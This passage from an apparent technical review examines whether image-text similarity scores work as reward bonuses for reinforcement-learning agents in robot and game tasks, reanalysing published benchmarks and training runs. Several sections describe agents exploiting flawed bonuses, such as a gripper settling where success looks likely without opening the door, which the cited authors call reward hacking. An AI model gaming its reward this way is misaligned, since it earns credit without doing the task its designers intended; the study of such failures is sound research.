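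Roy and colleagues also fine-tuned SigLIP2 in six ways on 132 expert recordings of other Meta-World tasks. The best method raised the average to 63. It scored at least 77 from every camera on the button and the drawer, but only 26, 22 and −7 from the three cameras on the door. Opening a door takes two stages, reaching the handle and then pulling it, and none of the six methods tracked that sequence reliably.

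### Eighteen steps forward

Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, built a small benchmark from successful ManiSkill recordings before using their score as an extra reward in training. It has six episodes: two of a robot opening a cabinet drawer, and one each of a four-legged robot walking to a target, an arm pushing a cube, an arm inserting a peg into a hole and an arm stacking one cube on another. Each episode supplies four frames, at 0, 33, 66 and 100% completion, which gives 18 forward steps between consecutive frames. A step counts as correct if the score rises by more than 0.001.

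The goal sentences describe end states, such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open", and the score adds a penalty to the CLIP similarity:

score = 0.7 × similarity to the goal sentence − 0.3 × similarity to the first frame

The similarity score rose on 13 of the 18 steps. Zhang and colleagues also compared the first frame with the last and found that the score was higher in the last frame in all six episodes, but it rose at every step in only two of them.

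Thirteen out of 18 is barely distinguishable from chance, since a fair coin gives 13 or more heads in 18 tosses with a probability of about 0.05. The steps also aren't independent, because neighbouring steps share a frame. Zhang and colleagues call a weight of 0.7 their best configuration, which suggests that they tried other weights, possibly on the same 24 frames.

The penalty makes the result even harder to interpret. The first frame has a similarity of 1 to itself, so it receives the full penalty of 0.3, and every frame that looks different receives less. If a later frame has a similarity of 0.95 to the first, its score gains 0.015 whatever it shows. The total would fall only if the match with the goal sentence dropped by more than 0.021. The perfect result on the six start-to-finish comparisons may therefore show only that the scene had changed. A frame in which the arm had knocked the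 cube off the table would gain in the same way. The six steps that start from the first frame also have this advantage. If the score was right on all six because of it, it was right on only seven of the other twelve steps.

Zhang and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that episodes always move forward from the initial state. This is true of their recordings of successful attempts, but an untrained agent can move away from the initial state in any direction.

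They compared CLIP with a method in which a generative model writes a description of each frame and a second model compares the description with the goal sentence. With two of the three prompts they tried, this method got 12 of 18 steps right. The third prompt allowed the model to output that no actions were completed, and it did so for every frame and got none right. CLIP got 13 steps right, but a difference of one step is no evidence that it tracks progress better. CLIP is clearly faster, taking about 5 milliseconds per frame, compared with about 2 seconds for the descriptions. For an agent that needs a bonus at every one of a million steps, processing the frames one at a time would take about an hour and a half with CLIP and about 23 days with the descriptions.

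### Small objects and camera angles

According to Zhang and colleagues, CLIP worked best where the picture changed most. They say the scores for the drawer and the walking robot rose reliably, although those tasks account for three episodes and their table shows only two in which the score rose throughout. The scores for the peg and the stacked cubes covered a much narrower range. CLIP shrinks each image to 224 by 224 pixels, and the version they used then divides it into squares of 32 by 32 pixels. The peg is about 2 centimetres across in the simulated scene and about 7 pixels across in the shrunken image, so it fits inside a single square. Only a few pixels change between a peg at the mouth of the hole and a peg fully inserted, while the arm holding it takes up far more of the picture.

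The camera angle can also affect an image's vector more than the task does. Zhou and colleagues computed vectors for images of five Meta-World tasks, each seen from three viewpoints. They plotted the vectors with t-SNE, which draws long vectors as points on a plane and tries to keep similar ones together. The points grouped by viewpoint rather than by task. Images of different tasks from the same viewpoint had more similar vectors than images of one task from different viewpoints.

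Zhou and colleagues infer that the score tracks changes of view instead of the agent's progress. This doesn't follow from the plot alone, because a fixed camera's view never changes during training. Even a large difference between viewpoints would do no harm if the score rose with progress within each of them. Roy and colleagues provide the missing evidence by measuring each camera separately. For the same drawer and the same sentence, the order correlation was −57 from one fixed camera and 20 from another. A designer who tests one camera position may therefore learn little about another, and averaging the three cameras did not fix the problem.

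### Changing the sentence or the order of events

A score could rise along a recording for reasons unrelated to the goal sentence, such as the arm gradually filling more of the frame. One way to check is to score the same recording against a different sentence. Zhou and colleagues did something similar when they used unmodified CLIP to compare images of five tasks with all five instructions. The correct pairs stood out only weakly, so the instruction about the drawer, for example, does little to separate pictures of the drawer from pictures of the door.

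In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 recordings of real robots and about nine paraphrases of each instruction, then had generative models grade the robot's progress from 1 to 5 under each wording. They counted a contradiction when a model gave the same recording a 1 or 2 under one wording and a 4 or 5 under another. GPT-5.1's grades were contradictory for 15% of recordings when the paraphrases used synonyms, and for 30% when they turned an action into an end state or the reverse. For a smaller model trained specifically to grade robot recordings, the rates were 3% and 9%.

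These models write a grade instead of computing a cosine, so the percentages do not carry over to CLIP scores. An agent in training also usually has one fixed sentence, so the contradiction would never appear. The risk is that a result depends on which sentence the designer chose. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with their description method, where phrasing the goal as an action led the generative model to repeat the goal's wording even at 0% completion, so their benchmark uses end states.

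Huang and colleagues went further and altered recordings or instructions so that the two no longer matched. They made four kinds of change:

- playing the frames backwards;
- negating the instruction, so that "do" became "do not do" or "avoid";
- joining two recordings and their two instructions, then swapping the order on one side only;
- joining them in the same way, then cutting one half from one side.

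The altered pairs still received high similarity scores in Montezuma's Revenge, MiniGrid and Crafter. Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned the models on each game, with about 80,000 examples for MiniGrid and Crafter together and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge, so unfamiliarity with the games does not fully explain these scores.

The four failures matter to different degrees. Few designers would write "do not open the door" as a goal, so the failure on negation mainly shows how little of a sentence's structure the vector captures. The failure on reversal is more serious, because a door swinging shut contains the same frames as a door swinging open, and a model that cannot tell the two apart would reward an agent for undoing its own work. The failure on order matters in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to fetch the key before going to the door.

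The cut pairs are harder to judge. If the recording shows only the first of two requested actions, a high score is a false positive only if partial progress should earn no reward. If the recording shows both actions but the instruction asks only for the first, the agent has arguably done what it was told, so a high score is not an error.

### States that recordings of success leave out

The fine-tuned models of Huang and colleagues had scored much better on ordinary test pairs. For the models built on CLIP, precision (the share of accepted pairs that really match) was about 0.98 in Crafter, 0.83 to 0.88 in Montezuma's Revenge and 0.70 to 0.73 in MiniGrid. (Versions built on the video model X-CLIP reached only about 0.2 in Crafter and MiniGrid.) False positive rewards still became common once agents trained with these models.

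Expert recordings rarely reveal when the score is too high for a wrong action, because experts rarely do anything wrong. Suppose the score rises steadily from 0.20 to 0.30 as an expert opens a door, but is 0.35 when the gripper is held at an odd angle beside the shut door. The expert never holds the gripper that way, so the recorded curve looks ideal. A learner tries thousands of poses and returns to those that earn a high bonus, so it is far more likely than the expert to find the error.

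Recordings of real mistakes would help, but they are scarce. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) assembled a dataset of 3,156 recordings of a real robot handling parcels and medicine bottles, and marked the frames in which the robot made errors such as dropping an object or closing its grip on nothing. Those frames make up about 1.3% of all frames, and every recording still ends in success. Researchers often substitute successful recordings played backwards, but Wang and colleagues warn that these can be physically implausible and need not resemble real mistakes.

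A poor curve can also make a useful bonus look useless. Suppose the frames along the expert's route score between 0.22 and 0.26 in no particular order, while frames where the arm points at the ceiling score 0.15. The correlation between score and frame order would be near zero, but the bonus would still draw the arm towards the door, where random movements are more likely to open it.

Roy and colleagues tested something close to this coarse guidance. For each task, they took 10,000 pairs of frames from random and mediocre attempts and checked whether the frame with the higher similarity score also had the higher hand-written Meta-World reward. Unmodified SigLIP2 ranked the pairs correctly 47% of the time on average, slightly worse than guessing, and the best fine-tuned version did so 69% of the time. The unmodified model did worst on the button and the drawer, at 41 to 45%. On the door, it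 scored 50 to 55% with single cameras and 57% with the scores from all three averaged, so similarity may give weak guidance on some tasks even where the expert curve looks almost flat.

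## Training runs that add the raw score to the task reward

A badly ordered score may still draw the arm towards the door, and only a training run can show whether it does. The fairest test is to train one agent on the sparse task reward and an otherwise identical agent on that reward plus the weighted score. Fu and colleagues ran this comparison to provide baselines for their own more elaborate method. Their comparison is the cleanest evidence on image-text models that have not been fine-tuned on the tasks being tested.

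### Ten robot tasks with and without the score

The comparison covers ten Meta-World tasks, from reaching a point to inserting a peg. Each agent trained with SAC for a million steps, with five random seeds per task, and was tested at the end. The policy received the exact positions of the arm and the objects from the simulator, so its failures could not be due to trouble seeing the objects. The camera images were used only to compute the bonus. The bonus weight ρ was 0.05, and the score came from LIV in one set of runs and from CLIP in another.

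With the task reward alone, the agents succeeded 37% of the time on average. Adding the LIV score lowered the average to 28%, while adding the CLIP score left it nearly unchanged at 38%. Agents trained on a similarity score alone never succeeded at any task, including closing a drawer, which all the other agents learned with every seed.

The other agents differed on only five of the ten tasks. Closing the drawer was too easy to tell them apart, and none of them ever pressed the button, pushed the puck to its goal, picked it up and placed it, or inserted the peg. The table gives success rates in percent.

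| Task | Task reward only | With LIV | With LIV, randomly projected | With CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open door | 50 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Open drawer | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reach a position | 60 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Close window | 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Open window | 80 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| Average over all ten | 37 | 28 | 24 | 38 |

The fourth column is a control. In those runs, Fu and colleagues passed the image and sentence vectors through two small networks with random, untrained weights before taking the cosine. Similar pictures still get similar scores, but which picture scores highest now depends little on the sentence. This scrambled score did almost as well as the real one, and it produced the same rise from 60 to 80 on the reaching task, the only task on which LIV helped. The gain there probably did not come from the meaning of the instruction.

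### How far five seeds can carry these differences

The trained policy is deterministic and the goal stays in one place, so each run either succeeds or fails when tested. With five seeds, each run accounts for 20 percentage points of the success rate. The gain on the reaching task is one more successful run, and the drop from 80% to 40% on the window task is two fewer. Five runs cannot give a rate of 50%, so that figure for the door task with the sparse reward alone is either a mistake or comes from a different number of seeds. If the true figure is 40% or 60%, agents trained on the task reward alone succeeded in 18 or 19 of 50 runs, compared with 14 for LIV and 19 for CLIP.

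The CLIP result is therefore a tie. If the LIV score had no effect and chance alone had divided each task's runs between the two groups, a gap of four or five runs in either direction would occur roughly a quarter to a third of the time. Detecting a real difference of nine points 80% of the time would have required about 20 seeds per task.

When Fu and colleagues randomized the goal's position in each attempt, the average success rate of the agent with only the task reward rose from 37% to 50%, a larger change than LIV produced. On the door task, it reached 78%. Some of the random positions are probably easy to reach by accident, which gives the agent an early success to learn from.

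The runs rule out a large benefit from adding the raw score on these tasks, but the averages alone don't show that it does harm. The door task is better evidence of harm, because Fu and colleagues also watched the arm, which settled in a corner and never succeeded during training. This suggests that an agent can do worse with the raw score added than with the task reward alone. Zhou and colleagues, who later reran the same baselines in the same code on eight tasks, nevertheless describe the agent with only the task reward as the lower bound on performance.

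### A stall without a shifted optimum

The task reward helps to explain the failure on the door. Fu and colleagues subtract 1 from it, so the agent receives −1 at every step without success and 0 at a step with success. The cosine cannot exceed 1, so the bonus cannot exceed 0.05, and the agent's total reward is at most −0.95 for each step it hovers beside the door. Once the arm is in a position to open the door, opening it brings a higher return than hovering, whether or not success ends the attempt. The agent therefore failed because its learning stalled, and not because the bonus made hovering more rewarding than opening the door, as it did in the earlier example.

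The subtraction also encourages some exploration. A newly initialized network estimates returns near 0, while an agent that never succeeds has a return of about −100. The estimated returns therefore tend to be lower for actions the agent has tried than for those it hasn't. But every failed attempt receives the same −1 per step, so only the similarity score still distinguishes good failed attempts from bad ones.

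Fu and colleagues also varied ρ on two tasks with random goals, opening the drawer and pressing the button. Large values usually did poorly, and small ones sometimes made learning slow or erratic. A large ρ can hurt a SAC agent without changing the best policy, because it makes the agent act less randomly and commit sooner to whatever scores well. However, they ran this sweep on their full method, which also corrects the score and lets a second agent take over at intervals, so the plain sum may be more sensitive to ρ.

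### Fine-tuned scores in three games

LIV and CLIP were not trained on Meta-World, so a better-adapted encoder might do better. However, similarity rewards did not help in Huang and colleagues' experiments, even though they fine-tuned their encoder on each game before training any agents. Their agents all used PPO, and each had an ordered list of instructions instead of a single goal sentence: 97 hand-written instructions for Montezuma's Revenge, a fixed route to a diamond in Crafter, and at least three objects to touch in turn in MiniGrid.

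The experiments used two similarity rewards. Pixl2R compares the latest frame with the current instruction, and ELLM- compares the instruction with how the scene has changed over a recent stretch of play. The experiments also included a comparison agent trained with DEIR, a novelty bonus that ignores the instructions.

| Reward added to the task reward | MiniGrid | Crafter | Montezuma's Revenge |
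|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain PPO) | 24.9 | 16.8 | 0.151 |
| Pixl2R | 12.4 | 9.4 | 0.142 |
| ELLM- | 19.4 | 10.8 | 0.150 |
| DEIR | 55.5 | 19.7 | 0.174 |

These scores combine the success rates s₁ to s_N on the N separate subtasks:

score = exp((ln(1 + s₁) + … + ln(1 + s_N)) / N) − 1

Because of the logarithm, learning a new subtask raises the score more than perfecting an old one. An agent that completes many of the steps can also score well without ever reaching the final goal. Both agents with a similarity reward scored below plain PPO in MiniGrid and Crafter, even though this measure should favour them, since the bonus is meant to reward completing those steps.

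The MiniGrid result is the most informative. Pixl2R halved the score of plain PPO, with a spread between runs of only 2.4. ELLM- scored 19.4 with a spread of 10.1, which is compatible with no effect. DEIR more than doubled plain PPO's score, so better exploration could help the agent, but the similarity rewards did not provide it.

In Crafter, the instructions themselves may be at fault. Huang and colleagues concede that their fixed route hindered the agent because it didn't cover what to do when zombies attack. Even a perfect similarity model would have rewarded the agent for following it.

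The methods score almost the same on Montezuma's Revenge because no agent got far enough for the bonuses to make much difference. If the formula uses percentages there, as it does in Crafter, a score of 0.15 is about what an agent would get by always completing three of the 97 instructions and none of the others.

In the published algorithm, the agent moves to the next instruction in the list once its scores for the current one add up to 2.0. At a steady score of 0.3, this takes seven steps, whatever the agent does. The agent can therefore collect a bonus for instructions it cannot yet carry out. The losses in the table reflect this rule as well as the encoders.

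### Scores that do speed up learning

*Video-Language Critic* (Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues, 2024) shows the clearest gain from plain addition. It also uses Meta-World, SAC and exact positions, and adds a weighted video-text score to a reward of 1 for success. The scoring model starts from CLIP's encoders, but replaces the cosine with a further network that takes up to 12 frames in order, together with the sentence, and outputs a number. The model is trained to match videos with their captions, with a penalty for every drop in the score during a successful video.

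One version of the model learned from 2,000 successful and 1,600 failed attempts across all 50 Meta-World tasks. To produce the failures, Alakuijala and colleagues replaced an expert's actions with random ones 70% of the time. Another version learned from about 698,000 recordings of real robots, only 0.33% of which show the robot simulated in Meta-World. The agents then trained on 25 tasks that can be solved with the hand-written dense reward. The table compares their success rates, in percent, when agents trained with the dense reward reach 98%.

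| Reward | 12 easier tasks | 13 harder tasks | All 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 53 | 62 | 58 |
| With score trained on Meta-World | 65 | 91 | 78 |
| With score trained on real robots | 54 | 72 | 63 |

(The agents do better on the harder tasks because the dense reward takes longer to solve those, which gives every agent more training before the comparison.)

The 20-point gain in the second row is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be luck. But it depends on 40 successful recordings of each task, and a designer who has those could use them to train the robot directly by imitation. The model trained on real robots needs no recordings of the task, but its gain of 5 points is smaller than its standard error. Agents trained with its score still learned to pull a handle sideways and to reach around a wall about seven times faster than with the task reward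 alone.

A third version of the model was trained on 40 of the tasks, and agents then used it on six others. Success rose from 41% to 72%, a gain of a little over two standard errors. This is the most encouraging result, since the model's training data included the robot and the table but not these six tasks.

Alakuijala and colleagues fine-tuned five earlier models on the same 40 tasks and tested them the same way. Agents reached 59% with LOReL, 50% with RoboCLIP, 29% with Voltron and 16% with R3M, compared with 41% for the task reward alone. Adeniji and colleagues had judged R3M's curve the best match for an expert's progress, so in this case a promising curve on successful recordings did not predict good training results. The figure for LIV is uncertain because the table gives an average of 39%, but the separate figures for easy and hard tasks, 30% and 63%, would give 52%.

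Goyal, Niekum and Mooney had already reported a gain in *PixL2R* (2020), which trained its encoders from scratch and was the source of one of the rewards that Huang and colleagues later rebuilt on CLIP. On 16 selected Meta-World scenarios, agents given both the language reward and the sparse reward did better on average than agents given only the sparse reward. The baselines used 15 seeds, three times as many as Fu and colleagues used. The language reward also improved on the hand-written dense reward, which the paper attributes to flaws in the dense reward.

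*MVR* (2026) combines a sparse success signal with a shaping term from multi-camera video and compares the result with training on Meta-World's dense reward. On the hammer task, success was 20% with the dense reward and 90% with the sparse reward plus the visual term. Adding the visual term to the dense reward left success at 20%, so the improvement came only when the dense reward was removed. An agent trained on the success signal alone might have improved just as much, so a sparse-only agent is needed to tell whether the visual term helped. On the push-back task, success was 60% with the dense reward and 0% with the sparse reward plus the visual term.

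### Small weights in Minecraft

*Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* gives the bonus a much smaller share of the reward. Its agents receive 100 for success, and their bonus is how far the probability that the goal sentence fits the scene exceeds chance. The paper compares bonus weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 on milking a cow and hunting one, using three versions of the score. A weight of 0.1 did best in five of the six combinations of task and score.

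A weight of 0.1 with a success reward of 100 is equivalent to ρ = 0.001 with a reward of 1, a fiftieth of the value that Fu and colleagues used. The excess probability is at most 1, so with a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that collected the maximum bonus forever would earn 10, far less than the 100 for milking the cow. At a weight of 1, it could earn up to 100, and the bonus would begin to compete with the task reward. The sweep helps to choose the weight, but it has no agent with a weight of zero, so it cannot show whether the bonus helps.

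*Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) goes further and withholds the bonus most of the time. Its agents receive 1 for obtaining the target item and, on the way, a bonus based on the average video-text score over the last 50 steps:

bonus = 0.005 × max(0, average score − 21)

The score is on a different scale from a cosine, and an average score of 25 gives a bonus of 0.02. The agent receives the bonus only when the score reaches a new high for the attempt, and every attempt ends after 1,000 steps. An agent that stands still in front of a cow soon stops receiving it. Raising the score gradually through many new highs still gives a larger total bonus than reaching the same score in one step, because each bonus depends on the score reached rather than the size of the increase.

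Both designs use scores from models trained on Minecraft videos. Fan and colleagues, who built the first of these models, score the latest 16 frames at each step, so the bonus can reflect a movement as well as a scene. They also store the attempts with the highest scores and train the agent to imitate them. This helps the agent learn more from rare good attempts, but it also reinforces any mistakes that were wrongly given high scores.

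### Reward-Zero and its dense baseline

Zhang and colleagues report that unmodified CLIP speeds up PPO in ManiSkill. Their score Φ is the one from their benchmark, which subtracts a penalty for resembling the first frame. From it they compute an activation, which should stay near 0 until the task is almost complete:

activation = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (Φ − 0.7)))

The bonus then has two parts:

bonus = base + β × activation × (1 + rise in Φ since the last step)

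The base is either Φ or its change since the last step, and β is a weight. When Φ falls, the change counts as zero.

The second part is not a difference between potentials, so Ng, Harada and Russell's guarantee does not cover it. Because only increases count, an agent that moves back and forth near the goal collects the extra reward each time it returns.

With CLIP, this part may hardly ever switch on. The cosine between an image and a sentence that fits it is typically around 0.3. If the frame still has a similarity of 0.8 to the first frame, then Φ = 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.8 = −0.03, and the activation is about 0.0007. Even a frame with no similarity to the first one would give an activation below 0.01. A threshold of 0.7 makes more sense for comparing two sentences, which is how Zhang and colleagues first define the score. Yet they report that β affected learning, with 0.1 doing better than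 0.05 or 0.2. Perhaps the runs used a different threshold, or β multiplied the whole bonus, or the differences between the curves are due to chance. They also recommend two different values of β, 0.5 in the description of the method and 0.1 in the experiments.

The main training curves come from a task in which a four-legged robot walks to a target. Over two million steps, PPO with the bonus reached a higher success rate than PPO without it, and its value estimates fluctuated less. But both agents also received a hand-made dense reward that guided the robot towards the target. The bonus was useful in this setting, but the experiment leaves open whether it would help an agent find its first success without that guidance. Zhang and colleagues also report a higher total reward, which is weak evidence if the total includes the bonus.

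### What separates the gains from the losses

An encoder's familiarity with the environment seems to help, but it is not enough. In Meta-World, unmodified LIV and CLIP brought no measurable benefit, and the largest gain came from a model trained on 3,600 Meta-World videos. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned their encoders, using about 80,000 examples in MiniGrid and Crafter, but saw no comparable gain. One likely reason is that their examples came from expert play, whereas Alakuijala and colleagues included failures and penalised scores that fell during a success. The form of the score also matters, since agents using models fine-tuned on the same 40 tasks reached success rates from 16% to 72%. The comparison between the two groups is loose because they also used different learning algorithms and tasks of very different lengths.

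Whether the camera can see the goal is a plausible second factor. In the puck-pushing task, Fu and colleagues note that the arm sometimes hides the puck or the goal, both of which are small, and plain LIV and CLIP never led to success there. The walking robot that Zhang and colleagues trained is large and moves across the picture. But an opening window is also easy to see, and LIV still failed in two of five runs on that task, while CLIP failed in none. Training on the same task with the goal in view and then hidden would test this more directly.

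The bonus weight ρ is harder to compare, because its effect depends on the range of the scores it multiplies. If the cosine similarity stays between 0.20 and 0.24 whatever the agent does, a weight of 0.05 makes the bonuses for any two steps differ by at most 0.002. With a score that varies between 0 and 1, the same weight allows differences 25 times as large. Alakuijala and colleagues normalise their score before adding it, which makes it easier to reuse one weight across tasks.

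The weight must also be chosen to fit the rule for ending an attempt, as the hovering example showed. But even a weight that doesn't change which policy is best, like the one in the door runs of Fu and colleagues, won't stop the arm from going into a corner if the score leads it there.

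## Where agents collect false rewards, and experiments that inject them

Success rates don't show what an agent did when it failed. Fu and colleagues plotted the gripper's path from above for one attempt at a window task and one at a door-opening task, alongside the path of an expert policy. At the window, the expert went to the handle, touched it and pushed it left. The trained agent stopped close to the window without touching the handle. At the door, the agent ignored the handle, went to where the gripper would be after the door had opened, and got stuck there, in a corner of the workspace.

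The window attempt nearly succeeds, because a few random movements beside the handle might catch the handle. The door attempt is worse because the gripper's position matches a picture of success, but the door is shut and out of reach, so small movements from there will not open it.

### Which reward produced the gripper paths

Fu and colleagues write in their text that these agents received only the similarity score, but in the caption under the plots they write that the agents also received the task reward. A later passage supports the caption, since they use the same paths there to explain why agents trained on both rewards did worse than agents trained on the task reward alone.

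The discrepancy matters little for the door. The agent never succeeded, so the task reward was the same at every step. Until the first success, both versions of the reward are therefore highest at the same positions, although the small bonus weight in the combined version would make SAC act more randomly.

This matters more for the window. Every agent trained on similarity alone failed to close it, so the plotted path would be typical of that group. With both rewards, three of five runs succeeded, but the plotted path would show one of the two failures.

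If the caption is right, both paths probably show stalled learning. The three successful window runs suggest that closing the window earned more reward than hovering beside it, and the door agent never succeeded, so it had nothing to compare with hovering. If the text is right, there was no task reward to displace, but the similarity score itself may be highest in the wrong place. This would be easy to check by adding up the scores along the expert's path and along the agent's. A higher total for the agent would mean that the wrong pose scores better, while a lower one would mean that the agent had not found the highest-scoring behaviour.

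### Reward maps and step offsets

*Overcoming Reward Model Noise in Instruction-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2024), an earlier version of *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, maps where agents collected the bonus in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. Larger circles on the map mark locations where the agent collected more bonus in total. The circles cover wide areas of the room, including places where the player is falling off a cliff. Huang and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent has learned to earn the reward without doing the task.

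The map is weaker evidence than that, because the total at a location depends on the number of visits as well as the score. A spot with a score of 0.25 and 1,000 visits gets a larger circle than one with a score of 0.35 and 100 visits. Untrained players fall often, so they would collect a lot of bonus in mid-air even if it didn't influence them. A map of where plain PPO goes would show whether the bonus makes falls more common. A fall loses a life and cuts off later bonuses, so falling is unlikely to be part of the best policy under the combined reward. If the bonus does encourage falling, the more likely reason is that learning has stalled.

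A map of this kind doesn't work when the camera view isn't fixed. Huang and colleagues instead counted the steps from the state where the agent received a reward to the state where it reached the instructed goal. They count a positive offset, where the reward came before the goal, as a false positive. A negative offset is a false negative, where the agent had already reached the goal but the model had failed to recognise it. Small positive offsets are weak evidence of harm, because the agent may only have been rewarded for partial progress.

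The agents received both kinds of false reward, and many of the offsets in MiniGrid were negative. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the game's abstract shapes. But their fine-tuned CLIP models had recognised 96 to 98% of the matching pairs in test recordings from MiniGrid, so there was little sign in those results that the models would miss successes in training.

Adding one of the similarity rewards to plain PPO halved its score in MiniGrid, where missed successes were common. This was the clearest loss, so it is hard to blame false positives alone. In 2023, Du and colleagues blamed false negatives when their learned model, which missed 11% of successes on average, could not train an agent. Separating the effects of the two kinds of error requires experiments that control both.

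### Removing true rewards and adding false ones

Huang and colleagues replaced the learned model with an oracle, a program that determines exactly whether the agent has reached a subgoal. They then damaged the oracle in two ways:

- In the false negative version, the agent receives rewards only at true subgoals, and each has a probability of x% of losing its reward.
- In the false positive version, every true subgoal keeps its reward, but the agent also receives a one-off reward of 0.1 at other locations, which cover x% of the map.

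Adding rewards lowered the final score more than removing them did. Huang and colleagues show this in a chart but don't give the values of x or the scores in the text, so the size of the difference is hard to judge. They used the result to justify a reward function that gives a reward only when the similarity is above a high threshold.

When an agent with a CLIP bonus does worse than one without, the cause could be false positives, false negatives, the scale of the bonus, poor instructions or the rule for moving to the next instruction. The experiments with the oracle vary only the injected errors, so those errors must have caused any consistent difference in the scores.

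However, the same x can produce a larger reward error in the false positive version than in the false negative version. Suppose a map has 400 squares and 8 subgoals worth 1 each. With x at 25%, the false negative version removes 2 subgoals on average, a loss of 2. The false positive version adds 0.1 on 100 squares, a gain of 10, which is more than all the true subgoals are worth together. In this example, the added reward is five times the removed reward at any value of x. The experiment may therefore show only that a large error does more harm than a small one. Matching the total reward added and removed would make the comparison fairer.

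The injected rewards also differ from real similarity errors. Real errors depend on what the scene looks like, so they cluster around poses that resemble success, such as the gripper's position after the door has opened. The injected rewards sit at fixed locations, apparently regardless of what the agent sees or does there. They are also all the same size, whereas a learned score has peaks. Each can be collected only once, so the agent has no reason to stay near it, which makes the test milder than the real problem in one respect, even if the total false reward is large.

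Whether the injected rewards changed the best policy depends on how many steps the agent has. With enough steps, the best policy collects the scattered rewards and still completes every subgoal, but when steps are limited, an agent may earn more by collecting the rewards on nearby squares and skipping a distant subgoal. Comparing the trained agent with a scripted player that completes every subgoal would settle the question. If the scripted player earned more total reward, the trained agent would not have learned the best policy, and its low score would be at least partly due to stalled learning.

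Huang and colleagues explained the result with a formula for the policy update:

update = [c · G_fail + (G_success − G_fail) · P(success)] × ∇π(a|s)

G_success is the average return of policies that reach the goal, G_fail is the average return of those that do not, P(success) is the probability that the current policy is one that reaches the goal, and c is a constant. The last factor, ∇π(a|s), is the change to the network that makes action a more likely in state s. According to Huang and colleagues, false positives raise G_fail, which shrinks the useful second term and enlarges the first, so the update deviates from the right direction.

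But both terms multiply the same ∇π(a|s), so they cannot point in different directions. When c = 1, the bracket is the average return, which increases with G_fail. A later version of the paper labels the derivation as deprecated because a reviewer found it problematic, and relies on the optimality-gap theorem instead. The intuition still holds without the formula. If failed attempts earn almost as much as successful ones, the algorithm has less to learn from.

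### Near misses and steps out of order

Injected errors are more realistic when they occur where an imperfect model would make them. Even a short instruction such as "cut down the tree" combines an action with an object, and a model may give a fairly high score when only one of them fits. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) simulated this error in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, whereas earlier studies of corrupted rewards had mostly reversed the sign of the reward, delayed it or let an attacker manipulate it. They used one reward that gave 1 for a full match and 0.5 for a partial one, and another that also ignored the order of the instructions, and tested both in three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge.

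The appendix to the 2024 paper reports a similar test with a slightly different rule for near misses. The simulated reward reads the player's coordinates from the game, and the task is to leave the room by a particular door. Huang and colleagues compared three versions:

- The exact reward pays when the player reaches the position in an instruction, provided that it has completed all the earlier ones.
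- The near-miss reward also pays a smaller amount when the player enters a circle around the target position.
- The out-of-order reward pays for later instructions even if the player has skipped earlier ones.

The novelty bonus was random network distillation. The table gives results over the three rooms. The area under the learning curve is larger when the agent earns more reward earlier in training.

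| Agent | Area under learning curve | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | all runs failed | 0 |
| PPO + exact reward | 0.287 | 100 |
| PPO + novelty | 0.550 | 100 |
| PPO + novelty + exact reward | 0.608 | 100 |
| PPO + novelty + near-miss reward | 0.183 | 73.3 |
| PPO + novelty + out-of-order reward | 0.051 | 16.7 |

With the exact reward, plain PPO went from complete failure to complete success, so a good bonus based on instructions can solve the exploration problem. The exact reward added little for an agent that already had a novelty bonus. Huang and colleagues call the combination a remarkable synergy, but the gain of 0.058 is smaller than the spread between runs, and they do not mark it as statistically significant. The losses from the two flawed rewards are statistically significant. When an agent already explores well, an instruction bonus seems able to improve its results only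 slightly but worsen them a lot.

The out-of-order agent kept pursuing the reward for the last instruction, "walk left to the door", without first fetching the key that opens it. A bonus based on a single goal sentence could fail in the same way, because a picture of the player beside the door looks much the same with or without the key. Huang and colleagues point out that completing every step still earns the highest total reward, so the best policy is unchanged. This is the clearest case of stalled learning in these experiments, and the novelty bonus did not solve the problem within the training budget. Starting some attempts with the key in hand would show whether experience of opening the door is enough for the agent to resume learning.

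The near-miss case is harder to classify. A player falling past a platform can pass through the circle around a target, so a fall may earn a reward. The movement maps show somewhat more visits to dead ends than with the exact reward, though Huang and colleagues say the two maps differ little. The spread in the learning-curve figure, 0.187, is as large as the average, which suggests that some runs learned reasonably well while others barely learned. If the player receives the smaller reward once per target, the best policy still leaves the room, and longer training might let the slow runs catch up. If the player receives it at every step inside the circle, staying there could become the best policy, and longer training would not help.

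Huang and colleagues also use this table to argue that false positives are worse than false negatives. They treat the agent with only a novelty bonus as one whose instruction reward consists entirely of false negatives, and it clearly beats the agents with false positives. This shows that a flawed bonus can be worse than none, but not that missing rewards are harmless when the agent is following the bonus. An instruction reward that is always missing can't mislead the agent, but one that is missing only at a bottleneck can, as in the example of the hidden handle. A fairer test would remove the instruction reward at one necessary step and keep it everywhere else.

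Learned similarity rewards did comparable damage to agents with a novelty bonus. In MiniGrid, agents with only the novelty bonus DEIR scored 55.6. Their score fell to 17.4 when Huang and colleagues added Pixl2R and to 31.0 when they added ELLM-. In Crafter, the score fell from 19.8 to 10.4 with Pixl2R and 11.9 with ELLM-. In Montezuma's Revenge, the score hardly changed, but those agents played the whole game for only 8 million frames, and mastering it takes about a billion.

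These results leave open whether a flawed bonus can still help an agent that explores poorly. The 2023 study suggests that it can. Huang and colleagues trained a language-based reward model on 5,000 annotated clips of the game. Plain PPO struggled in all three rooms, whereas PPO with the language reward found some solutions, with modest success rates. It still had trouble in the room that required the most intricate sequence of actions. The 2024 table does not include plain PPO with the near-miss reward. That run would show more directly whether a bonus with known errors is better than none when the agent has no other help with exploration.

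## Training runs that correct, filter or interrupt the bonus

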